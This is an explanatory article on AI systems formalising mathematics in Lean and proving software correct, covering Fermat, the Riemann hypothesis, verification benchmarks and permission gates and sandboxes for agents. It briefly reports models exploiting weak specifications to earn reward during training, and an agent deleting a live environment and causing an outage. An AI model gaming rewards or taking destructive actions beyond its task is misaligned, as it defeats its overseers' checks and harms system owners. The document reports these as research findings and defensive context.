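Research mathematics lacks two advantages of contest problems, which have short solutions and have always been solved before. Much of it also rests on theory that Mathlib lacks. According to slides from the developers of *Lean*, Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines in 2026, after years of work by over 750 contributors. An early sign that AI could handle research-level material was the formalisation of sphere-packing proofs. Maryna Viazovska had found the densest packing of spheres in 8 dimensions and then, with colleagues, in 24. A group of mathematicians was formalising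 the 8-dimensional proof when, in early 2026, an AI agent called Gauss, from the company Math, Inc., completed the formalisation and went on to the 24-dimensional proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. In outline, a solution would produce an unusual curve called the Frey curve. Wiles showed that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a much simpler modular form would also have to exist, but no such form exists.

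Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project in 2024 to formalise the theorem in Lean. Its first phase has funding until 2029 and aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. Peng, who also works at Anthropic, wanted to see how far Claude could get. The successful run began on 7 August 2026 and reached the final theorem on 17 August.

Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the success. Code from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. The model was internal and roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not mention any special training for mathematics.

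The agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, plus about 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files. The agents generated about six billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Hales's earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years.

The agents overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening. Later, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step that another agent had estimated would take weeks, mostly because it had already written the hard part for something else.

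People supplied almost no mathematics during the run. Peng occasionally told the agents which part to work on, and the team wrote the single line that states the theorem. But the agents followed a published exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, so they did not have to discover why the theorem is true. They also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human-written project.

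The platform's mark of "proved" was not conclusive, because Prove2Me had compiled the cards separately. The next morning, the team recompiled all of them outside the platform, then built the whole tree as one project. The build would have failed if any `sorry` had remained or if the theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory while compiling the proof and that Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

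The proof is correct but poorly engineered. Claude listed the defects when asked. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean forced changes in 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. A mathematician can tolerate this, since a theorem once proved stays proved, but it would be a much bigger problem for someone who has to keep a proof in step with software that changes every week.

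### Whole libraries

By then, other teams were formalising entire reference works. In November 2026, Axiom announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy, within which they found their own tasks. The hard part was keeping thousands of definitions consistent, because each result depends on earlier ones. Axiom used models it had trained for mathematics, whereas the Fermat run used a general-purpose model.

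The Stacks figures work out to about 2,100 lines of Lean per page. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human original is called the de Bruijn factor. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that the factor is very large in that field, which would explain why people have formalised so few of its theorems. A large factor is less of an obstacle when an AI system writes the formal proof.

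Agents can also formalise theorems on smaller budgets. According to Anthropic, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

In all of these cases the theorem was already known to be true, and the agents had a human proof to follow. That is a limitation if the goal is new mathematics, but it matters less for compliance, because an engineer who designs a spending gate generally knows why it is safe and needs that reason turned into a formal proof. An agent would have to discover a proof itself when nobody knows why a system obeys its rule, or whether it does.

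### New theorems

To find a new proof, a system has to choose an approach without knowing whether it will work. Lean can also help with this. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalises parts of an argument while still looking for the rest, and seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that by May 2026 journals had accepted new results by Axiom, each with a conventional paper for human readers and a Lean proof for the checker. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. According to a Xena post, around 45% came with Lean code, though the post also counts 290 such papers, which would be 40%. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main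 theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem; it published whatever code went with each paper.

That leaves roughly 250 papers, about a third of the total, whose Lean code at least states the main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked those statements and proofs, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel always catches but a tired referee may miss.

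### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that wherever this function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, the real part of its input is exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines that proves the hypothesis. The library also proves the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

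Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude contributed.

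Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since laid out the core argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, describes one of its central ideas, constructing objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. These properties are in tension for ordinary numbers too, since a positive number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ can't be smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. In the proof, this tension yields estimates tied to the value 1/2.

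Checking began within hours. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it, and the proof assumes nothing beyond Mathlib and the usual axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of the individual checks. Several checks used an export, a 62-gigabyte file that contains the raw proof and no executable code. The table gives the published standing of the original proof.

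| Check | Standing |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Passed on 20 November |
| Look for extra axioms | None beyond Lean's standard three |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Passed on 20 November |
| Lean's own kernel, full export | Complete according to the communities' statement of 21 November; still running in Sutherland's log on 22 November |
| nanoda, full export | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
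| con-leche, full export | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron, full export | An older version could not process the proof on 20 November; the communities list con-ron among the checkers that verified it |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised the limit on computation steps |
| Compare the theorems with reference statements | Two tools found that all five main theorems match |

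The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel was still checking the export on 22 November. The communities may have relied on somebody else's run, since dozens of people were checking the same files. In any case, the kernel had already accepted every file separately. The con-leche result is particularly strong evidence because that checker has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he wrote the checker that summer, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and its rivals.

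A second version of the proof has made the unresolved issues less important. The original was roundabout. Volunteers who tried to shorten it found that deleting unused code would save at most about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the library, while the rest builds the theory it needs. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewrite of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable one of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Sernau and Claude expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the old file boundaries had hidden, and then restructured the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

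Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. The compact version compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. It proves the same five theorems, and Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accept it. Rubinstein finished his own check on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Human understanding lags behind. When the compact version came out, no mathematician had read it in full. The second draft of Rubinstein's written account was 265 pages long and still lacked proofs of several intermediate results. Two other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, were written largely by AI, and at the start of December people had not independently reviewed either in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its rules require publication,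 a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the result to the zeta functions of certain number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. Its Lean code compiles, but it takes three theorems from the literature as axioms instead of proving them. An independent check the next day confirmed that there are exactly three. Someone still has to compare these axioms with the published theorems, because Lean accepts any statement declared as an axiom.

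## How well can AI prove that software is correct?

For decades, labour was the main obstacle to proving software correct. The seL4 operating-system core took roughly 20 person-years and the C compiler CompCert about six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often contain three to ten lines of proof for every line of code. AI agents can now do much of this work. By late 2026 they could prove most small functions correct and complete the proofs for many small codebases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used them on compiled code from real libraries. They are still less reliable on software than on mathematics, especially when a property depends on everything a program has done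 so far.

### What software proofs need

The spending gate handled its requests by recursion, which suits Lean. Most production code uses loops instead, and changes its variables as it runs. Here is a day of spending written that way in Dafny. This version also keeps a list of approved payments:

```dafny
function Sum(s: seq<nat>): nat {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else Sum(s[..|s|-1]) + s[|s|-1]
}

method Day(requests: seq<nat>, limit: nat)
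    returns (approved: seq<nat>)
  ensures Sum(approved) <= limit
{
  approved := [];
  var total: nat := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < |requests|
    invariant i <= |requests|
    invariant total == Sum(approved)
    invariant total <= limit
  {
    var r: nat := requests[i];
    if total + r <= limit {
      assert (approved + [r])[..|approved|] == approved;
      approved := approved + [r];
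      total := total + r;
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification that the approved payments never add up to more than the limit. The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny can't check each pass separately. It relies on loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The solver assumes the invariants at the start of one pass and checks them at the end, so this is again a proof by induction.

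If the author leaves out `total == Sum(approved)`, the program is still correct but the proof fails. The solver can still derive that `total` is within the limit, but nothing connects `total` to the payments in the list. The specification never mentions `total`, so whoever writes the proof has to notice the connection. The `assert` line is a smaller hint to the solver that adding a payment to the end of the list leaves the rest unchanged. No algorithm can find suitable invariants for every correct program.

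Software proofs also lack a shared vocabulary. A proof in a mathematics benchmark mostly uses definitions from Mathlib, which models have seen many times. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriSoftBench* that a project that verifies a compiler defines its own programming language, its own rules for how programs run and its own lemmas about both. Models also have little verified code to learn from. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) found about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only about 120,000 Dafny files.

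Finally, the parts of a program depend on each other. A lemma about one function may support proofs in many other modules, and a small edit to the function can break all of those proofs.

### Single functions

DafnyBench is the easiest of the common tests. It consists of 782 verified programs with the invariants and assertions removed, and the model has to put them back. Claude 3 Opus solved 68% when the benchmark appeared in 2024. AxDafny, which returns Dafny's error messages to the model for up to 20 rounds, reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That figure comes from Breen and colleagues at Axiomatic AI, the company that built AxDafny, though they followed the benchmark's original rules.

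In vericoding, the model receives only a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues released a benchmark of more than 12,000 such tasks in September 2025. In their tests, 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.3% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks were solved by at least one model. Dafny and Verus use automated solvers, which probably explains part of the gap.

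The Lean figure is badly out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, selected for their better specifications. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these in the original study, and GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under nearly the same procedure. GPT-5.4 had five attempts at each task, could not reason before answering, and saw only its latest failed attempt. When Yao let it reason, keep its whole history and search Mathlib, it solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

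So most of the improvement came from a better way of working, although developers also train newer models to use it. The 423 tasks include Verina, a set of 189 problems curated at UC Berkeley, on which GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% within ten calls. It scored only 19.4% on 62 tasks about arithmetic with the very large numbers used in cryptography.

Tan, who like Yao wrote a thesis under Tegmark, tried to improve the models themselves by rewarding open models for Dafny programs that passed the verifier. Such training is riskier for software than for mathematics, because a model can be rewarded for a useless program that satisfies a weak specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were partly exploiting such specifications. After Tan filtered out the bad tasks, a further round of training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

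A program can be proved correct and still run too slowly or use too much memory. Breen and colleagues turned 250 problems from programming competitions into Dafny tasks. AxDafny solved 56.4% of them, but only 28% of the hard ones. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% overall. They then ran AxDafny's verified solutions on the competitions' tests. Of the 75 solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, and of the 52 to medium problems, 6 passed. The rest ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from Dafny's translation into Python, but the specifications also set no limit on running time. For example, a program that sorts a list by trying every possible order meets the usual specification of sorting.

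### Theorems inside a larger project

VeriSoftBench, a harder benchmark, contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including work on compilers and cryptographic protocols. In each task, the model has to prove one theorem about an existing program. Xin and colleagues gave each general-purpose model eight attempts, with up to three rounds of repair per attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro did best. It proved 34.8% of the theorems when given as much of the project as fit in its context, and 41.0% when the researchers picked out the definitions and lemmas that the known proof uses. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 23.2% and 31.2% under the same two conditions. Finding the relevant lemmas was therefore part of the difficulty, but the models failed on most theorems even when the researchers found the lemmas for them. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for mathematics in Lean, proved only about 5%.

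Harmonic's Aristotle did much better, scoring 69% on a subset of 100 theorems. But Gemini scored 65% on this subset, where both had extra help because they could see all the lemmas before the theorem in its file. Xin and colleagues ran these tests themselves, whereas many published scores for commercial provers come from the companies that sell them. The models date from around the end of 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

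### Whole repositories

Someone who relies on a program needs more than one theorem about it. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could prove that a whole repository (all the files in a project) meets every specification in a set. They translated 43 real repositories into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from Dafny, Verus or Rocq. These contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. In a bank ledger example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero.

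An agent solves a repository only if it proves every specification, because the program may violate any specification the agent leaves unproved. The agent is not allowed to change the specifications. In one mode the agent writes both the code and the proofs, and in the other it receives working code and writes only the proofs. Each run lasts up to 90 minutes.

| Model and setting | Solved, code and proof (of 43) | Solved, proof only (of 43) | Total cost, code and proof |
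|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | 25 | $2,865 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | $1,983 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | $928 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | $633 |

At its highest effort, GPT-5.5 cost about $67 per repository, far less than years of expert labour would cost. It proved 87.3% of all specifications when it also wrote the code. Yet every model failed on the same ten repositories in both modes. Combining the models would not have solved more repositories, because the others solved none that GPT-5.5 missed.

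### Why good provers leave repositories unfinished

The average repository in Vero has 63 specifications. If GPT-5.5's failures were spread randomly, it would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of proving all 63. It proved every specification in 27 repositories, so its failures must be concentrated in certain repositories. In most repositories it proved everything or nearly everything, and in a few it lacked an idea needed to prove many of the specifications.

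The clearest case is `piggybank`, a blockchain contract that stores money until its owner smashes it. Every model in both modes proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same six. Each of the 17 concerns a single call, such as the requirement that only the owner can smash the bank, and an agent can prove it by working through the cases. The other six concern every state that the blockchain can reach. One of them requires the contract's own record of its balance to match the blockchain's whenever no payment is pending. To prove that, an agent has to find an invariant that every possible call preserves, then use induction over the whole history. The spending gate was a simpler version of the same problem, with `gate_safe` covering one request and `day_safe` covering any number, and its invariant was obvious.

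Specifications also shared helper lemmas in 80 of the 82 runs that finished a repository. Across all 82 runs, helper lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof text. Ye and colleagues counted how many layers of lemmas each specification needed in one of GPT-5.5's sets of proofs. In other runs where agents also wrote the code, specifications that needed no helper lemma by that count passed 84% of the time, while those that needed at least four layers passed 51%. An agent that works on the specifications one by one has little reason to build the lower layers.

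Agents also settled on their code too early. GPT-5.5 had typically finished its implementation after half an hour and spent the rest of the time adding proofs. When a proof got stuck, the agents kept working on it and seldom redesigned the code to make the proof easier. Necula and Lee had recommended such changes in 1996. In a few runs, the agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. In five of these cases that Ye and colleagues examined, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler algorithms were correct but less efficient.

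Few of the unfinished repositories were close to complete. GPT-5.5 left 16 unfinished when it wrote both code and proofs, and nine of them had more than ten specifications left to prove. Some failures resulted from Vero's strict rules. In `base58`, a small text-encoding library, GPT-5.5 failed 28 of 53 specifications because it had Lean's compiler confirm a claim case by case instead of giving the kernel a proof. Vero rejects this because the result would then depend on the compiler being correct, as well as the kernel.

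The time limit also held back some models. Claude Opus 4.8 had typically written only 195 lines of proof after half an hour and was still writing when its time ran out. Ye and colleagues tested no models newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem used a newer model, worked for eleven days and shared a searchable store of lemmas, much like the library Vero's agents failed to build. A similar set-up might finish some of the ten unsolved repositories.

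Vero is also easier than real projects in some ways. People had already written and reviewed the specifications. The collection has few programs that do several things at once, and the agents did not have to keep their proofs working as the software changed.

### Cryptographic code at Ethereum

Engineers have also tried AI provers on software in use. An early report, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager".

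*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes similar limits in a project for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. The project verifies code from systems that run a program and produce a cryptographic proof of the computation. A mistake in one small function could silently invalidate all of these proofs or let a false one through.

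In this method, a tool first translates the production code from the programming language Rust into Lean. An engineer then writes a specification or takes one from a library of formalised cryptography. People and AI systems share the work of proving that the translated code meets the specification, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

The team applied this to eight targets, but reports only two theorems that an AI proved by itself. The AI was Aleph, a prover whose maker, Logical Intelligence, claims a score of 99.4% on PutnamBench. Both theorems concern a short function that decides how far to shrink a problem in one round of a cryptographic test. One states that the result never exceeds a set maximum, and the other that it never overshoots the final size. As published, the second theorem covers only rounds with no further input to come.

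Aleph sensibly proved small lemmas about the translated code, such as one that recovers the intermediate result from a successful sequence of steps, and built the main proofs from them. The provers generally did well with branches, simple arithmetic and routine unfolding of definitions. People still had to find the loop invariants, select lemmas for specialised algebra and decide what to assume about outside code. Klaus and colleagues conclude that AI sped up part of the work but did not change its basic structure.

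Translation is another weak point, because if the Lean version of a function behaves differently from the Rust original, the theorem is about the wrong program. An independent analysis had found such differences in the output of one translation tool, so the team used it only for simple functions. Lean proofs for SP1, another system that certifies computations, show that a number of its internal constraints correctly implement instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. According to the Ethereum Foundation, anyone who relies on those proofs must trust the translations from Rust and from the official description of RISC-V, as well as the theorem statements and their axioms.

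### From crash tests to proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much larger project, which avoided translating source code by working on the finished machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

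The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library. This solves much of the specification problem, because somebody has already decided how to call the library and what counts as a failure. Claude turned the tests into statements of roughly this form:

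```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    no memory-safety error and no failed assertion
```

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that a program is allowed to use, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a machine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantees cover 239 entry points. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

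The work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026). One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Another was a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs, so it could update at least some of the proofs when the code changed.

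These theorems are much weaker than full correctness. An image decoder that turned every picture into a black square would satisfy them as long as it never crashed. They apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and only to versions that contain all their libraries in one file. They also assume that mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux match the real ones. Most phones and servers use other processors, where the same source code compiles to different instructions, so the proofs don't carry over directly to the copies most people run. Still, no human team had the time to write even a weak proof for so many libraries.

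### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind proved much more about one important library, libsignal, which does the encryption for the messaging app Signal. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified a version compiled for Arm processors, the kind in most phones.

Gemini 4 Carbon agents first described the processor's instructions, registers and memory in Lean, and how Linux runs a program. Agents and people then worked together to draft specifications for the cryptography, and the agents wrote more than 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect the individual machine instructions to those specifications. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind has published the paper and the proofs, so outsiders can check them.

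The result shows rapid progress. In May 2026, Tan reported weak results from a much smaller system on a test built from the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. Vero's agents had the most difficulty keeping a large set of definitions and proofs consistent, and the DeepMind project did this from the protocol down to single instructions. But people set the project's scope and planned its stages, whereas Vero's agents had to organise the work themselves.

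The proof concerns Signal's encryption library, not the rest of the app, and it can't stop someone from reading messages on an unlocked phone. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in concluding that "Signal is safe".

### Permission gates and sandboxes

An AI agent works inside ordinary software that limits what it can do. This software includes permission gates, such as the spending gate, and sandboxes, which let the agent's programs reach only certain files and network addresses. The same methods apply to this software as to any other program.

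Gates are among the easiest programs to prove correct. They can be short, and their designers can choose a structure that makes the proof simple. A gate that approves only a few payments a minute can use the slow but provable code that agents tend to write. Amazon set a precedent by formally verifying Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. As Tan notes, the proofs are about a version of Cedar written in Lean, and Amazon's engineers test whether the Rust version that customers run behaves the same way. The Signal project suggests that agents could replace such testing with a proof about the compiled program.

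A useful theorem about a gate has to cover every sequence of requests. Every model failed to prove this kind of property for `piggybank`. Designers can make the proof easier by limiting what the gate stores, since a gate that stores one running total has a much simpler invariant than one that tracks refunds, shared budgets and expiring permissions.

Simultaneous requests are harder to handle. Suppose two requests for 600 arrive at the same moment and are handled by two copies of the spending gate. Each copy reads a total of 0 and approves its request because 600 is within the limit of 1,000, so the agent spends 1,200. The theorem `day_safe` is still true, but it describes a gate that handles one request at a time. The designer can put all requests in a single queue, so that the theorem applies again, or prove a harder theorem about every order in which the two copies might act. Vero and Anthropic's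 proofs offer little evidence that AI can prove the harder kind of theorem, because Vero has few concurrent programs and Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded ones.

A sandbox contains more code than a gate, and current agents can verify some parts but not others. For instance, to restrict an agent to approved websites, the sandbox must compare network addresses with a list and check the certificates websites use to identify themselves. In Vero, GPT-5.5 proved all 68 specifications for Python's network address module. On `verdict`, a certificate checker, every model failed the same seven specifications. Four of them concern wildcard names, such as `*.example.com`, where a mistake could let the agent connect to a site that only appears to be on the list.

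Proofs like Anthropic's could remove one common way to escape a sandbox, which is to exploit a memory error in code that reads untrusted files. The sandbox would still depend on the operating system and the processor. Researchers have verified the seL4 kernel, but most agents run on Linux, which is far larger.

None of this helps if the agent already has permission to do the damage. Tan describes an incident in late 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had autonomous access to a live system. Its fix for a routine problem was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. A provably correct gate would have allowed the deletion unless someone had written a rule against it.

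## Who decides what must be proved?

AI agents can now prove that many programs meet a specification, but they are much less reliable at writing one. In the Vero tests, people wrote the specifications. Most software has no specification, and for many laws it may be impossible to write one. The value of a proof therefore often depends on the judgement of whoever decided what to prove.

### Three ways to get a specification wrong

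A specification can be too weak, too strong, or precise about the wrong thing. The spending gate, which is supposed to stop an agent from spending more than 1,000 a day, can have a specification with any of these faults.

A specification is too weak if bad programs meet it. Suppose it requires only that no single approved payment exceed 1,000. The faulty gate that ignores the running total meets this requirement. The theorem `day_safe` rules that gate out, but it is too weak in another way. A gate that refuses every request keeps the total at 0, so it satisfies `day_safe` and is useless. The specification also has to require the gate to approve any request that fits:

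```lean
theorem gate_useful (total r : Nat) (h : total + r ≤ limit) :
    gate total r = total + r := by
  unfold gate
  exact if_pos h
```

A specification is too strong if good programs fail it. Someone who wants the agent to use its whole budget of 1,000 might require the gate to approve the largest total that the budget and the day's requests allow. If requests for 300 and then 800 arrive, the largest total is 800, so the gate should refuse the 300. But if the 800 never arrives, the gate should approve the 300. No gate that answers each request as it comes in can meet this specification. Engineers usually notice such a mistake because the proof fails, but they may repair it badly, for example by assuming that each day's requests never add up to more than 1,000. The proof would then succeed, but it would not cover the days when requests exceed the budget, which are the days when the gate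 is needed.

The third mistake is to specify the wrong limit, which can happen even when the logic is sound. Suppose the company gives its agent two accounts, each with its own gate. The agent pays 600 from one account and 500 from the other. Both gates satisfy `day_safe` and `gate_useful`, but the company has lost 1,100 because the specification limits spending per account, and the company wanted a limit per agent. Applying the limit to the combined total fixes this, but someone still has to decide whether a refund restores the budget and whether payments by a second agent count if the first one hired it. Someone also has to define "a day", because a limit per calendar day lets the agent spend 1,000 at 23:59 and another 1,000 at 00:01. A proof assistant can't detect these problems because it has no information about what the company wanted beyond the specification.

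Experts make such mistakes too. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks, including Verina. They also show how easy it is to write a weak specification. In their example, a program has to report whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 3, 4, 1, 2. A draft specification requires that if the program answers "true", the list is of this kind, so a program that always answers "false" meets it. The draft needed "if and only if" instead of "if".

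### Formal specifications for 500 real issues

The most detailed evidence on whether AI can write specifications comes from Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026). *SWE-PROOF* builds on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents. It has 500 issues that people reported to 12 open-source Python projects, each with its fix and tests that a correct fix must pass. A typical fix adds only four lines and removes two.

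In one of these issues, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. The first requirement alone would be too weak, because an enormous box would meet it.

An AI agent wrote each specification after seeing the issue, the correct fix and the tests. It also translated the faulty code and the fixed code into a language that a verifier could handle. The verifier had to accept the fixed version and reject both the faulty one and most versions in which Ma and colleagues had changed a single operator. Other AI models then looked for correct programs that the specification excluded and wrong programs that it allowed. When a fix called existing functions, the agent usually modelled them. Otherwise,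 it described them with axioms, which the pipeline tested against the real functions on random inputs. The process ran separately for three formal systems: Lean, Velvet (a verifier built on Lean) and Nagini (a verifier for Python).

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix all 500 issues under various conditions. The figures for conditions with a specification are averages over the three formal systems.

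| What Claude had | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code | Passing the tests | 85.0% |
| The issue and the code | Passing the tests and an audit | 58.2% |
| A verifier and its own specification | Passing the tests | 84.8% |
| The location of the fix | Passing the tests | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | Passing the tests | 95.1% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | Passing the tests, with a proof | 94.2% |

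Of Claude's 500 patches, 425 passed the original tests. An AI auditor then wrote new tests to look for inputs on which the official fix passed and Claude's patch failed, and found them for 134 of the 425, or nearly a third. (Ma and colleagues say about a quarter because they count from all 500 issues.) Some of these patches may be acceptable, because two sensible fixes can differ on an unusual input.

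A correct specification raised the success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. Part of the gain came from knowing which functions to change, which alone raised the rate to 88.2%. A carefully structured English specification also helped Claude. It passed the tests on 97.8% of the issues, but only 80.0% also passed an audit. The formal version was better at excluding errors that the tests missed.

The agent that wrote the correct specifications had seen the answer, an advantage that no ordinary author has. In one issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, the reporter suggested capping a threshold at 1, but the official fix set it to infinity. An agent that faithfully formalised the report would have written a specification that the official fix violates. Depending on the formal system, between 11 and 37 of the 500 specifications had to include information missing from the issue.

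Claude did no better when it had to write its own specification than when it had none. In a separate experiment, it wrote only specifications, each with a program to show that it could be met, and three AI auditors judged them. About 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the required behaviour. For instance, if a fix involved two functions, the specification might describe one correctly and omit the other. About 13% were too strong for correct code to meet, and only 4% allowed a wrong version of a function they described. Reviewers may find omissions harder to spot than false statements, because no line is wrong.

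An agent that misunderstands an issue tends to put the same misunderstanding into its specification and its code, and a proof then confirms that the two agree. On issues that Claude failed to fix, 92% of its specifications failed the audit, compared with 51% on issues it fixed.

Ma and colleagues tested only one model, and AI auditors made many of the judgements. Their method also works only on tasks that change the values a program computes. They could not write a usable specification for 22 of the 266 larger tasks they took from SWE-bench Pro, and most of those 22 only moved or renamed code. Every task also came with a known correct fix to check the specification against, which a regulator does not have when specifying a new kind of agent.

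### Turning law into code

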